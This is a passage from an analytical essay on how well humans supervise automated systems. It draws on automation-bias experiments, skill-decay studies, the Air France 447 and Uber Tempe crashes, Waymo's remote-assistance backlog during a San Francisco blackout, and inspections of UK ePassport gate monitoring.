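Reichenbach and colleagues examined how each of the 11 mistakes happened. Six students had not opened all the readings they needed, which is complacency in its usual sense. The other five had opened everything and followed the aid anyway. When the experimenters stopped the simulation and asked what the readings had shown, four of these five seemed to have taken in little of them. Only one apparently knew that the readings contradicted the aid and still trusted it. Eleven mistakes are too few to give reliable proportions, but they fit Parasuraman and Manzey's account of automation bias as mostly a failure of attention. They also show that a record of an operator's clicks, or even eye movements, cannot prove that the operator took in the readings.

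An aid can also fail by giving no advice. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015), in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, compared missing advice with wrong advice in a similar process-control simulation. Two groups of volunteers had several trials with a perfect aid, which made diagnosis faster, more accurate and less tiring, while a control group had no aid. Then, without warning, the aid gave one aided group a wrong diagnosis and the other no diagnosis. Both failures made people slower and less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy far more than missing advice did.

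Wickens and colleagues treat the effect of wrong advice as automation bias and the effect of missing advice as complacency, and conclude that automation bias is more serious. This is reasonable for decision aids, but it doesn't apply to monitoring. An operator whose aid fails to diagnose a known fault still knows the fault exists, while a pilot may get no sign that the autopilot has stopped working.

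### When skipping a check is sensible

In 2000 the human factors researchers Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued that a missed failure does not necessarily mean the operator checked too little, as the experiments so far assume. An operator cannot watch several displays at once, so even one who divides attention optimally will sometimes be looking at the fuel gauge when an engine gauge goes wrong. A miss therefore proves complacency only if the operator checked less often than was optimal, and most studies had not calculated the optimal rate. In their view, people who check a system less often because it seldom fails may be right to do so.

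The operator's own calculation is simple in outline. Let p be the chance that the system is wrong in a particular case, L the loss that the operator would feel from letting the error through, and c the effort of checking. If a check always finds the error, it is worth making when

p × L > c.

If a check finds only a share s of errors, the left-hand side becomes p × s × L, so a less effective check is less often worth making.

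As an invented example, suppose that checking a diagnosis takes one minute, and that accepting a wrong one gives the operator 30 minutes of extra work. Checking then saves time on average only if the aid is wrong more than once in 30 cases.

| Aid's error rate | Best policy for the operator | Errors let through in 1,000 cases | Minutes lost in 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Check every case | 0 | 1,000 |
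| 5% | Check every case | 0 | 1,000 |
| 2% | Check none | 20 | 600 |
| 0.1% | Check none | 1 | 30 |

Cutting the aid's error rate from 5% to 2% raises the number of errors that get through from none to 20, because checking is no longer worth the operator's time. Yet the operator is better off, losing 600 minutes instead of 1,000. A more reliable system can therefore make its supervisor less watchful, and even increase the number of undetected failures, without anybody behaving foolishly. As with the decision criterion, though, the operator weighs only his own losses. If each wrong diagnosis also takes 3,000 minutes of somebody else's time, checking every case would be worthwhile even at an error rate of 0.1%, so an organisation has to calculate for itself whether checking is worthwhile.

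Operators rarely know p and have to learn it from experience. One standard estimate, Laplace's rule of succession, puts the chance of a failure in the next case at (f + 1)/(n + 2), where n is the number of cases so far and f the number of failures. An operator in the example who used this rule would stop checking after 29 correct diagnoses in a row, when the estimate drops to 1 in 31. If the next diagnosis were wrong, the estimate would jump to 1 in 16, and it would take another 29 correct diagnoses to bring it back below 1 in 30. A single failure should therefore change the operator's estimate much more than a single success does. Reichenbach and colleagues saw this pattern in their students' ratings of trust in the aid, which rose gradually while the aid worked and dropped sharply when it failed. Students who met a failure at the start regained some trust over the next sessions, but never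 trusted the aid as much as students who had not.

The spacecraft experiments partly answer Moray and Inagaki, because the experimenters know which readings an operator needs to verify each diagnosis. But the experiments don't show whether people check at anything like the optimal rate, since complete verification isn't the same as optimal verification. The students were also recording carbon dioxide levels and answering the icon, and nobody had told them how to weigh these jobs against an undetected error. Those who skipped readings disobeyed an instruction to check everything, but it is impossible to say whether they also misjudged what was worth their time.

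In *Detecting Automation Failures in a Simulated Supervisory Control Environment* (Foroughi, Sibley and colleagues, 2019), 96 volunteers each watched three automated displays at once, with reliabilities of 70%, 85% and 95%. Eye tracking showed that they spread their attention almost equally instead of watching the less reliable displays more. They also detected failures almost equally well on all three displays, though they did worse when the workload was high. They failed to notice about two and a half times as many of the automation's misses as of its false alarms.

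This counts against the idea that operators automatically watch a reliable system less. It counts just as much against the idea that they calculate how often to check each display, because looking equally at all three means checking the best one too much or the worst one too little. Foroughi and colleagues conclude that people by default trust a group of systems as a whole. If so, adding one unreliable gauge to a control panel might make the operator more suspicious of the others. The experiment does not show how someone would behave after hours with a single 95% reliable system and nothing worse to compare it with. Even that system fails in one case out of 20, which is more often than an autopilot does.

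### Does more automation make failures worse?

Systems differ in their degree of automation as well as their reliability. The degree of automation is the share of a task that a system performs, where the task includes gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A warning light has a low degree of automation, an aid that also recommends a response has a higher one, and a system that carries out the response has a higher one still.

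Linda Onnasch, Wickens and two colleagues pooled 18 experiments in 2014. As the degree of automation increased, routine performance clearly improved and workload fell, though less consistently. But when the automation failed, people who had used more automation tended to perform worse, and they understood the situation less well. These problems were most likely when the system moved from analysing information to choosing the action. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the taller a tree is, the harder it falls. The meta-analysis combined results by their statistical significance, so it gives better evidence about the effect's direction than its size.

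Individual experiments don't always fit this pattern neatly. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, gave 56 students the spacecraft task with one of three aids or none. The first aid only diagnosed the fault, the second also listed the right actions, and the third carried them out once the student agreed. Students who had used the third aid had trouble returning to manual work, but they showed no more complacency or automation bias than students who had used the first. A likely reason is that all three aids gave the same diagnosis, so students had the same opportunity to accept it unchecked.

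Manzey and colleagues also describe earlier studies with mixed results. Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder tested pilots whose simulated aircraft was icing up. One aid told the pilots whether the ice was on the wing or the tailplane, and another also told them what to do. When either aid was wrong, pilots performed worse than with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's movement that the aid was mistaken. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended an action. But Bernd Lorenz and colleagues found that people using the most automated aid in a process-control task spent more time checking its diagnoses and coped better when it broke down completely. That aid acted on its own unless the operator vetoed it within a fixed time, and having a set period for checking may have led operators to check more.

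People can perform better when they have to take part in diagnosing faults. Gawron describes a study by José Kerstholt and Peter Passenier in which 30 maritime students used one of two systems that gave identical advice. One required the student to type in readings from the affected equipment before it offered a diagnosis, and the other was fully automatic. Students with the fully automatic system took more wrong actions. When the experimenters removed both systems, the students who had typed in readings also diagnosed faults more methodically.

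Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that laboratory findings of this kind apply to real work. Students in these experiments usually learn a simplified task in a few hours and then do it alone. In a 2019 paper, Jamieson and Skraaning reported that the predicted trade-off did not appear among licensed nuclear power plant operators working in a realistic control-room simulator. Professional operators know their plant well and have procedures to follow, which could protect them from losing track of what the automation is doing.

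Wickens, Onnasch and two colleagues replied that the study was not a proper test. They objected to the automation it used and to how it assessed the operators' grasp of the situation. They pointed out that it didn't measure routine performance, so it could not show whether more automation brought the usual benefit, and that it may have included too few operators to detect a real drawback. They also thought that the operators' own ratings showed some of the expected pattern. These serious objections weaken the evidence against the trade-off, but they are not evidence that it occurs among experienced crews. The lumberjack effect is a fairly consistent laboratory finding, but nobody yet knows how large it is in a working control room.

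### Overruling a system that is right

People can also rely too little on a good system. In 2025 Tobias Rieger, Onnasch, Eileen Roesler and Manzey published a paper in *IEEE Transactions on Human-Machine Systems* on why highly reliable decision support systems often lead to suboptimal performance. *Why putting humans in the loop can make decision-making with AI worse*, an article in the psychology magazine In-Mind, cites the paper as evidence that when an aid is more accurate than a person, the two together often do worse than the aid alone, though better than the person alone. The usual reason is that people reject correct advice.

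People's tendency to give an aid's advice too little weight matters more as aids improve. In *Ironic efficiency in automation-aided signal detection*, volunteers judged whether a signal was present with the help of an aid that was right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The two better aids improved their performance, and the worst one did not. The volunteers gave all three too little weight. This hardly mattered with the 60% aid, whose advice was of little use anyway, but with the 96% aid they fell far short of what they could have achieved. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, found the same pattern among 127 people. Their volunteers also fell further short when the task was difficult, which is when people most need the aid because their own judgement is least reliable.

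A calculation shows how a conscientious operator can make a good system worse. Suppose an aid is right in 96% of cases, half the cases are targets and both kinds of error are equally bad. The operator's d′ is 1.5, so without help he would be right 77% of the time. Suppose also that he and the aid tend to make mistakes on different cases. Because the aid is right 96 times for every 4 times it is wrong, the operator should overrule it only if his own evidence favours the other answer by more than 24 to 1.

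| When the operator overrules the aid | Aid's errors corrected | New errors introduced | Total errors in 10,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 400 |
| Own evidence stronger than 24 to 1 | 30 | 20 | 390 |
| Own evidence stronger than 4 to 1 | 170 | 450 | 680 |
| Whenever own evidence points the other way | 310 | 2,180 | 2,270 |

Someone who overrules the aid on evidence of 4 to 1 makes the combined result much worse, even though he corrects over 40% of the aid's errors. The aid is right so often that he has far more chances to overrule good advice than to correct bad advice. Anyone who counted only the errors he caught would think his supervision was excellent. Even the ideal operator in the second row removes only about ten errors in 10,000 cases.

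These totals give every error equal weight, as is usual in such experiments. Where misses do far more harm than false alarms, the operator should be readier to overrule an "all clear" than an alarm, and a drop in overall accuracy could be acceptable. Wiczorek and Meyer (2019) note that accidents in highly technical industries often follow an inadequate response to an available alarm.

In-Mind suggests several reasons why people overrule good advice from an automated aid. They underestimate how accurate the aid is, even after seeing the figures, and they find human judgement easier to trust. Above all, people who are responsible for a decision want to contribute to it, and merely approving a machine's decision feels wrong to them.

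The same kind of operator can check a machine too little and also overrule it too much, probably depending on whether checking takes time from other work. In the gauge and spacecraft experiments it did, and people often didn't check. In the signal detection experiments, the evidence was already in front of them and judging it was their whole job, so they formed their own opinion and gave it too much weight. A passport officer, who has the traveller and the photograph in front of him, is closer to the second situation, although studies of face matching also find that a computer's wrong verdict can lead people to make the same mistake.

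## Can a person who has only been watching take over in an emergency?

An operator who notices a failure still has to work out what the process is doing, choose a response and carry it out, often while the situation gets worse. Someone who has only been watching is at a disadvantage because they haven't followed the process closely or kept in practice.

### Noticing and understanding

Situation awareness is the human factors term for an operator's grasp of what is going on. Endsley divides it into perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task and predicting what will happen next. A pilot might read the airspeed correctly, for instance, without realising that the wing is about to stall.

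In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris tested how automation affects situation awareness. Volunteers made navigation decisions with an expert system, a program that uses stored rules to recommend or make choices. Some decided everything themselves, some shared the decisions with the program and some only watched it decide. When the program failed, people with poor situation awareness took longer to decide. Those who had only watched knew the basic facts about as well as those who had worked by hand, but understood less of what the facts meant. People who had kept some control lost less situation awareness. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing, which would explain why showing an operator more data may not help.

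Sometimes people don't take in the facts at all. In *Repeated Induction of Inattentional Blindness in a Simulated Aviation Environment*, Kennedy, Stephens and colleagues studied how often people miss something plainly visible but unexpected while attending to something else. At a NASA research centre, 60 non-pilots carried out the last five minutes of a simulated landing. About ten seconds before touchdown, a truck drove onto the runway. The screens then went blank and the participants answered questions about what they had seen. They later repeated the landing with a small plane crossing in front of them.

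| Who controlled the aircraft | Missed the truck | Missed the plane |
|---|---|---|
| Automation controlled path and speed | 17 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Participant steered, automation controlled speed | 10 of 20 | 7 of 20 |
| Participant controlled path and speed | 15 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

In all, 42 of the 60 missed the truck. This is weak evidence against automation, because people who flew entirely by hand missed the truck almost as often as those who only watched. The group that shared the work with the automation did best. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that the people flying by hand were too busy to look, while the people watching had spare attention but weren't using it. The second landing supports this. Questions after the first landing had made clear that something could appear on the runway. The watchers then halved their misses and rated the task as more demanding, while those flying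 by hand hardly improved. Trained pilots know they must check the runway, so they would probably miss fewer obstacles than these volunteers.

### How long it takes to take over

Driving researchers have timed takeovers more often than anyone else. In a typical experiment, a simulated car drives itself until it gives a warning, and researchers measure the time until the driver first brakes or steers. In 2019 Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues pooled 129 studies and found an average takeover time of a little under three seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a phone or looking at another task. They responded sooner if the situation was urgent, the warning used sound or vibration, or they had already experienced a takeover in the same experiment.

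Drivers may need much longer than the three-second average to take over safely. In the pooled data, response times varied more when the average was longer, so conditions that slowed the typical driver also produced some very slow ones, and a car's designer has to allow for the slowest. These drivers were also warned to take over. If the system failed without detecting the failure, they would have to notice it themselves. Drivers can also grab the wheel before they understand the situation. Natasha Merat and colleagues reported in 2014 that drivers who resumed control in a simulator took around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering.

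In one of Merat's tests, described in Marc Green's *Death By Uber 3*, another vehicle appeared from the left three seconds before it entered the driver's lane. People driving by hand responded in about 0.9 seconds, while people supervising a highly automated car took about 2.4 seconds. Green, a forensic consultant, expects supervisors on real roads to respond more slowly still, because the session lasted only 40 minutes and people in experiments know that somebody is watching them.

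### What happens to skills that people stop using

Losing the skill to take over is more serious than being slow to catch up, because enough time would fix only the slowness. Bainbridge expected both manual control skills and knowledge of the process to fade in people who only supervise.

In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested how well 16 airline pilots could fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with varying levels of automation. They graded the pilots' flying and asked them at intervals what they were thinking about. Even pilots who said they seldom practised could still scan their instruments and control the aircraft by hand. They had much more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires. Without the map display, some lost track of where they were or of which navigation step came next, and some failed to recognise that an instrument had gone wrong.

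These results suggest that Bainbridge was too pessimistic about manual skills but right to worry about thinking skills, at least for people who once learned to fly thoroughly. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation flew did worse at the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues inferred that pilots may keep these skills if they stay mentally engaged while supervising. But the sample was only 16 pilots, and nobody had measured their skills before they came to rely on automation. So mind wandering might erode the skills, or pilots with weak skills might be more inclined to let their thoughts wander.

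In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues looked at colonoscopy, in which a doctor searches the bowel with a camera for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced an AI system that marks suspected growths on the screen. After that, the date of the examination determined whether the doctor had the AI's help. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system was introduced with those done without AI in the three months after.

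| Examinations | Patients in whom the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 226 of 795 (28.4%) |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 145 of 648 (22.4%) |

The fall was 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so inexperience cannot explain the result. Many people have taken it as proof that AI makes doctors worse.

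The study does not prove that AI caused the decline, because it had no comparison group of doctors who worked through the same months without AI. The results were adjusted for patients' age and sex, but other things may have differed between the two periods. Colonoscopies at the centres rose from about 800 in the first period to nearly 1,400 in the second, and busier doctors may have searched less carefully. A result that the headlines left out makes such explanations more plausible. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in about 25% of the patients they examined with AI, which is lower than the 28.4% they had managed without it in the first. Either the doctors had got worse even with the AI's help, or something else about the patients or the work had reduced detection both with and without AI.

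Even if AI caused the fall in detection, three months is a short time for an expert to lose a skill. The doctors might instead have got used to waiting for a marker to appear, and if so, they could recover their old habits quickly. A stronger test would follow doctors at centres that introduce AI and at similar centres that don't, and check whether detection recovers when the AI is removed.

### Air France 447

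On the night of 31 May 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris with 228 people aboard. The French air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed its last minutes from the flight recorders that search teams recovered from the Atlantic floor almost two years later. The captain left the cockpit to rest at about 2:02 UTC, leaving two copilots in charge. The aircraft was cruising at 35,000 feet on autopilot.

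By 2:10:05, ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The readings became wrong, and the autopilot and then the automatic thrust disconnected. The copilot who was flying said "I have the controls" and pulled the nose up. The aircraft had also switched to a control mode that no longer protected it against stalling, the loss of lift when a wing meets the air at too steep an angle.

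At 2:10:16 the other copilot said they had lost the speeds. He read out messages from the warning display in a disorganised way, noticed that the aircraft was climbing and asked his colleague several times to descend. His colleague lowered the nose somewhat, but the aircraft kept climbing. By about 2:10:36 the speed on the left-hand display was correct again, after being wrong for 29 seconds.

At 2:10:51 the stall warning sounded for 54 seconds. The copilot who was flying applied full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aircraft peaked at about 38,000 feet and started to fall. At 2:11:37 the other copilot took over the controls, but the first copilot took them back almost at once.

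The captain returned at about 2:11:42, when the aircraft was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. The stall warning then stopped because it depended on airspeed readings that had become invalid. About half a minute later, the copilot flying pushed the nose down, which was the right thing to do, but this made the readings valid again and restarted the warning that the wrong action had silenced. The aircraft hit the sea at 2:14:28, less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone aboard died.

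The crew noticed the failure immediately and named it within 11 seconds, but they never understood it. They did not connect the missing airspeed readings with the procedure for that fault, which is to hold a known nose angle and thrust, and they never recognised the stall. The copilot in the left-hand seat had flown 204 hours in the previous six months but had made only nine landings, so those hours included little of the work that keeps handling skills fresh.

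Flying's *The Final Chapter* linked almost all the causes to crew training and expectations. The BEA found that the crew had not been trained to fly the aircraft by hand at high altitude or to deal with unreliable speeds there. It also found that the cockpit gave no clear sign that the computers had detected conflicting speeds, and that guidance bars that repeatedly disappeared and reappeared on the displays may have encouraged the pilot to keep the nose up. Earlier crews had met the same fault and failed to apply the procedure, but airlines, manufacturers and regulators had not noticed. The BEA's 41 safety recommendations covered certification, cockpit design, simulators and the supervision of airlines as well as training.

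Those earlier crews also landed safely, so the accident is no guide to how often a takeover fails.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, Uber was testing a self-driving Volvo in Tempe, Arizona, with one operator behind the wheel to step in if the software failed. At 9:58 p.m., the car had been driving itself for about 19 minutes and was travelling at 45 miles an hour when a woman began to push her bicycle across the road. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) is the official account of the crash that followed. Smart Cities Dive and *Blind Spot*, a DeepLearning.AI article, give more detail on how the software behaved.

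| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The sensors detected the woman, but the software kept changing its classification of her and never predicted her path |
| 1.5 | The software planned to steer around her, treating her as a stationary object |
| 1.2 | The software registered an imminent collision, but Uber had not allowed it to brake hard |
| About 1 | The operator looked up from the direction of her phone |
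| 0.2 | The car alerted the operator that it was slowing down |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer left |
| 0 | The car hit and killed the woman at 39 miles an hour |

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or at least hit her at a lower speed. Green disagrees, arguing that many ordinary drivers would have hit her. He also argues that a supervisor who had completed the same route 72 times without incident would have reacted more slowly than an ordinary driver, even with her eyes on the road.

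Merat's response times suggest that this disagreement depends on when a person could have seen the woman. A car at 45 miles an hour covers about 20 metres a second and needs about 29 metres to stop under hard braking. A driver who responds in 0.9 seconds must therefore see a hazard at least 2.3 seconds before the car would reach it, and a supervisor who responds in 2.4 seconds must see it at least 3.8 seconds before. Both could have stopped if they had seen the woman when the sensors did. But the sensors included lasers, and a person looking down a street at night may see much less. If she became visible only three seconds before the car would have reached her, the driver would have stopped in time and the supervisor would have hit her at about 34 miles an hour. Response times vary a good deal with the situation, so these figures are not enough to settle the case.

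The NTSB blamed Uber as well as the operator. It found that Uber had assessed risks poorly, supervised its operators ineffectively and done too little about automation complacency, which the NTSB considered a predictable result of the job. Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and emergency braking without fully replacing them, and relied on the operator instead. Less than five months before the crash, it had also cut the number of operators in each car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). The NTSB also criticised Arizona's transport department for weak oversight of testing, and the pedestrian for crossing where she did while impaired by drugs.

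Uber's design left the hardest part of the job to the operator. The software could steer and brake in ordinary traffic, which she could easily have handled herself, but it could not brake hard in an emergency, when she had about a second to react.

### One operator for many machines

In both accidents, each machine had at least one operator. Companies save far more when one person looks after many machines, which can work well if the machines need help at different times. It works worst when a single event affects them all.

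The robotaxi company Waymo uses this arrangement, although its staff cannot take the wheel. When one of its cars is unsure what to do, it sends a question to a remote agent, who answers with advice that the car can accept or reject. The agents do not watch any car continuously, so they come to each problem without having followed the events that led up to it. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 agents are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. Agents can also make mistakes. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, describes an NTSB investigation of a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from an agent and illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out.

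On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation blacked out almost a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes request confirmation from a human agent that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day and that a surge in these requests created a backlog. The company had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was much smaller, and they had caused no such trouble in smaller power cuts.

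Waymo (2026) gave California's utilities regulator a more detailed account. The first lights failed at about noon, and for several hours the cars had no notable problems. At about 5 p.m. requests rose well above their usual level and answers slowed, so some cars stood waiting at junctions. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the blacked-out area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these stops the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest staff or emergency workers had to move it. Waymo points out that the count of stops includes ordinary traffic delays.

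According to Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* (2026), San Francisco's mayor texted Waymo's chief executive at 5:46 p.m. that a car was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire. The county's transportation authority, SFCTA, reports that Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and obstructed firefighters at two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. It also reports that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

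A staff that is ample on a normal day can fail badly in an emergency. Suppose answering a request takes one minute and each car normally drives for 99 minutes between requests. A fleet of 3,000 cars then keeps 30 agents busy on average. Because the cars run into trouble independently, their requests rarely bunch together, and 70 agents leave a comfortable margin. Now suppose a power cut affects 829 cars, and each of them drives for only nine minutes between requests.

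| Situation | Agents needed to answer at once | Average wait with 70 agents | Affected cars standing still |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal day | 30 | Almost none | 8 |
| Power cut | 105 | 6.7 minutes | About 380 |

With enough agents, only about 83 of the affected cars would be standing still at any moment. With 70, the queue grows until so many cars are waiting that the rest no longer make new requests faster than the agents can answer them. The change is abrupt. If the affected cars needed help half as often, 70 agents would just about keep up. If all cities share the same agents, a car in Phoenix would also wait nearly seven minutes because the lights had failed in San Francisco.

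The request rates are invented, and fewer than 829 cars would have been in the area at any one time, so the example doesn't estimate what happened that evening. Nobody outside Waymo can make that estimate, because Waymo and the six other firms Markey questioned all refused to say how often their vehicles need help.

A shortage of agents may not have been the only cause of the delays. CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* reports that the cars lost contact with their base when the mobile network failed, though Waymo's own accounts do not mention this. Waymo told the same hearing that its system had been overwhelmed. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law professor Bryant Walker Smith speculated that poor methods for sorting and assigning requests could make delays grow beyond what a staff shortage would cause. He noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so agents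 who answered requests in the order they arrived might be helping a car that was still blocked.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the stoppages looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. In Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), he argued that regulators should demand proof the cars could cope with an earthquake. Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, wanted the government to require backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. They would have to be available at short notice for an event that might happen once in several years, and would get very little practice in the meantime.

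Waymo has mostly tried to reduce the number of requests. It can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer confirmation requests, and a sudden rise in requests about dead traffic lights triggers an alert. These changes should help in the next power cut, but other events can also affect many cars at once. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymo cars got stuck in traffic after a fireworks display in San Francisco on 4 July 2026, and that some ran out of power. It is unclear from the available account whether remote agents played any part.

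Aurora, which runs driverless trucks, describes a different safeguard. Its vice president Gerardo Interiano (2026) told Markey in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that a truck must remain safe even if nobody answers its request for help, for example by pulling off the motorway. A late answer then delays the truck instead of leaving it in the way of a fire engine. But the truck has to find a safe place to stop on its own, and this may be hardest in the kind of emergency that keeps every agent busy.

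## How well do officers supervise automated passport gates?

Impostors are very rare at passport gates, and the gate has usually accepted or rejected the traveller before the officer looks. In other respects, supervising a gate should be easier than supervising an autopilot or a self-driving car, because a mistake doesn't kill anyone within seconds and an officer with doubts can stop the traveller, ask questions and look again. Inspectors have watched British officers do this work, and psychologists have tested how well people compare faces, both unaided and when shown a computer's answer.

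### From the passport reader to the referrals desk

A traveller puts a passport on the gate's reader, which copies the photograph stored on the chip, and a camera takes new pictures of the traveller's face. Carragher and Hancock (2022) explain in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* that the software turns each picture into a list of numbers, typically 128 to 512, and calculates how similar the two lists are. If the similarity is above a set threshold, called the decision criterion, the gate treats the pictures as showing the same person.

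The British system also looks the traveller up in Home Office records, including a watchlist. If it finds no problem, the doors open. Otherwise the traveller has to see an officer, who can look up a code giving the reason.

The most detailed account of how officers work at the gates is *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024) by David Neal, then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration. He reports that in 2023 there were 293 gates at 21 UK ports of entry and ten more at British border controls in Brussels and Paris. Border Force, the agency that operates the gates, staffs them with officers in three posts.

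- The roving officer watches the queue for travellers who need a closer look before they reach a gate, especially children and people who may be at risk.
- The monitoring officer watches the gates on screens and can intervene in their operation.
- The referrals officer deals face to face with travellers the gates have refused, and has to find out whether each one is an impostor or has some harmless problem, such as an unreadable passport.

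The roving officer looks for signs that the gates cannot detect, such as a child who seems afraid of the adult beside them. The gates compare faces and search records, and the officer does not check the gates' decisions. Removing this officer would therefore remove a check that the gates do not make.

### What inspectors saw in May 2023

Neal's office had already examined the gates between June 2020 and January 2021. Its inspectors heard that automation made vulnerable travellers harder to spot. At Glasgow Airport, according to the immigration law service EIN, officers told the inspectors they had identified potential victims of modern slavery by closing the gates for certain "high risk" flights and seeing every passenger themselves. This is an anecdote, with no count of the victims officers found when the gates were open.

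ICIBI's report on that first inspection, *An inspection of ePassport gates*, made 15 recommendations, including that nobody should work as monitoring officer for more than an hour at a time. Border Force's procedures already recommended a maximum of 30 minutes, in line with Frontex guidance, and set an absolute limit of an hour. The Home Office accepted the recommendation in its *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* and said it had reissued the instructions.

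In May 2023, inspectors visited Heathrow Terminal 4, Luton and Stansted to see what had changed. Officers at all three airports said they regularly monitored the gates for more than an hour. At Stansted, inspectors saw officers monitor them for an hour and 45 minutes, and officers said managers routinely scheduled them for about 90 minutes. An officer at Luton had been at the screens for almost two hours. Managers there often sent the relief officer to another job because the airport was busy. Yet the Home Office considered the recommendation closed that month because it had reissued the instructions and would monitor compliance.

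It is uncertain how much harm the long stints do. In Mackworth's experiment, most of the decline in detection came within the first hour. If monitoring a gate is similar, an officer who stays for 105 minutes may do little worse than one who stops at 60, and a strict 30-minute limit would help more than enforcing the one-hour limit. Rest may also help less with matching faces than with watching Mackworth's pointer. In long sessions of face matching, people increasingly mistake two different people for the same person. A 2015 paper on this problem by Alenezi, Bindemann and colleagues is subtitled *Enforced rest and desk-switching cannot maintain identification accuracy*.

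Monitoring officers also had many gates to watch. *Human-computer interaction in face matching* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2018) reports that Frontex expects one person to supervise up to seven gates at once. Luton had up to two monitoring officers for its 15 gates. Stansted had three at the monitoring station for up to 30 open gates, or up to ten each if they shared them equally. Stansted's gates also broke down four times in two hours. During the breakdowns, much of the monitoring officers' job was logging faults and trying to restart the system, although Border Force's procedures say that a monitoring officer is not a "machine minder".

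Roving officers were stretched even further. Border Force recommends at least two when more than ten gates are open, but Neal's inspectors never saw more than one. At Stansted, one officer covered the queue for 30 gates, which had outgrown its marked area. Staff said the gates sometimes ran with no roving officer, and managers had listed this on their risk register three months in a row. Roving officers also spent time opening barriers and explaining how to use the gates, which airport staff should have done. One at Heathrow spoke to no passengers during 20 minutes of observation, and thought spotting unaccompanied children was the monitoring officer's job.

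Inspectors at Stansted had earlier asked for enough roving officers, particularly when 15 or more gates were in use. The Home Office accepted the recommendation in its *Formal Response Stansted* and promised to review the guidance in time for summer 2018. But after the 2021 inspection, it rejected a recommendation to ensure two roving officers whenever ten or more gates were open, saying that managers on the ground should decide.

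Most officers at the referrals desks seemed alert and understood their work, but much of it had nothing to do with impostors. At Luton and Stansted, many of the people they saw were EU citizens with permission to live in Britain. The gates had refused them because Home Office records still showed an earlier, unsuccessful application. These travellers take up officers' time, and they also make impostors rarer among the people at the desk and therefore harder to catch. Deleting the outdated records would help with both problems.

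Officers also had trouble reaching each other. Many had no radio, so they shouted or waved across the hall. When a traveller at Heathrow triggered an alert, the referrals officer left the desk to deal with it, and a monitoring officer had to call the control room on his own mobile phone. A manager arrived eight minutes later and asked whether somebody had called.

The clearest success involved a gate at Stansted whose exit doors stuck open, so that somebody could have walked through unchecked. A monitoring officer noticed at once, left the screens, stopped a traveller who was leaving and asked a colleague whether the system had cleared that person, which it had. Leaving the screens broke the guidance that monitoring officers should stay at their station, but Neal thought the swift response had prevented a potential breach. The case supports Hollnagel and Dekker's argument that people make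 systems safer by adapting when something unexpected happens. But a door stuck open is easy to see, and this success doesn't show that an officer would notice a gate accepting an impostor, because the doors would then open and close as usual.

Neal concluded that protection of the border was "neither effective nor efficient", but his inspectors had observed working conditions, not measured how many impostors got through. To measure that, they would have had to send test impostors through the gates or recheck a sample of accepted travellers. Border Force's own data could not provide this figure either. An older computer system had given local managers the numbers of travellers who failed the face comparison and who had unreadable passports. By 2023, managers got a weekly report with little more than total arrivals and referrals.

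The Home Office fully accepted five of the six new recommendations and partly accepted the other in its *Response to the re-inspection of ePassport gates* (2024). This is weak evidence of change, since it had accepted the one-hour limit before. The inspectorate has warned that accepting a recommendation is not the same as implementing it, according to Civil Service World's *Immigration watchdog urges Home Office to address continued delays to inspection reports*. The inspectorate's re-inspections in 2023–24 again found recommendations that the Home Office had accepted but not carried out.

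### How well people match faces without help

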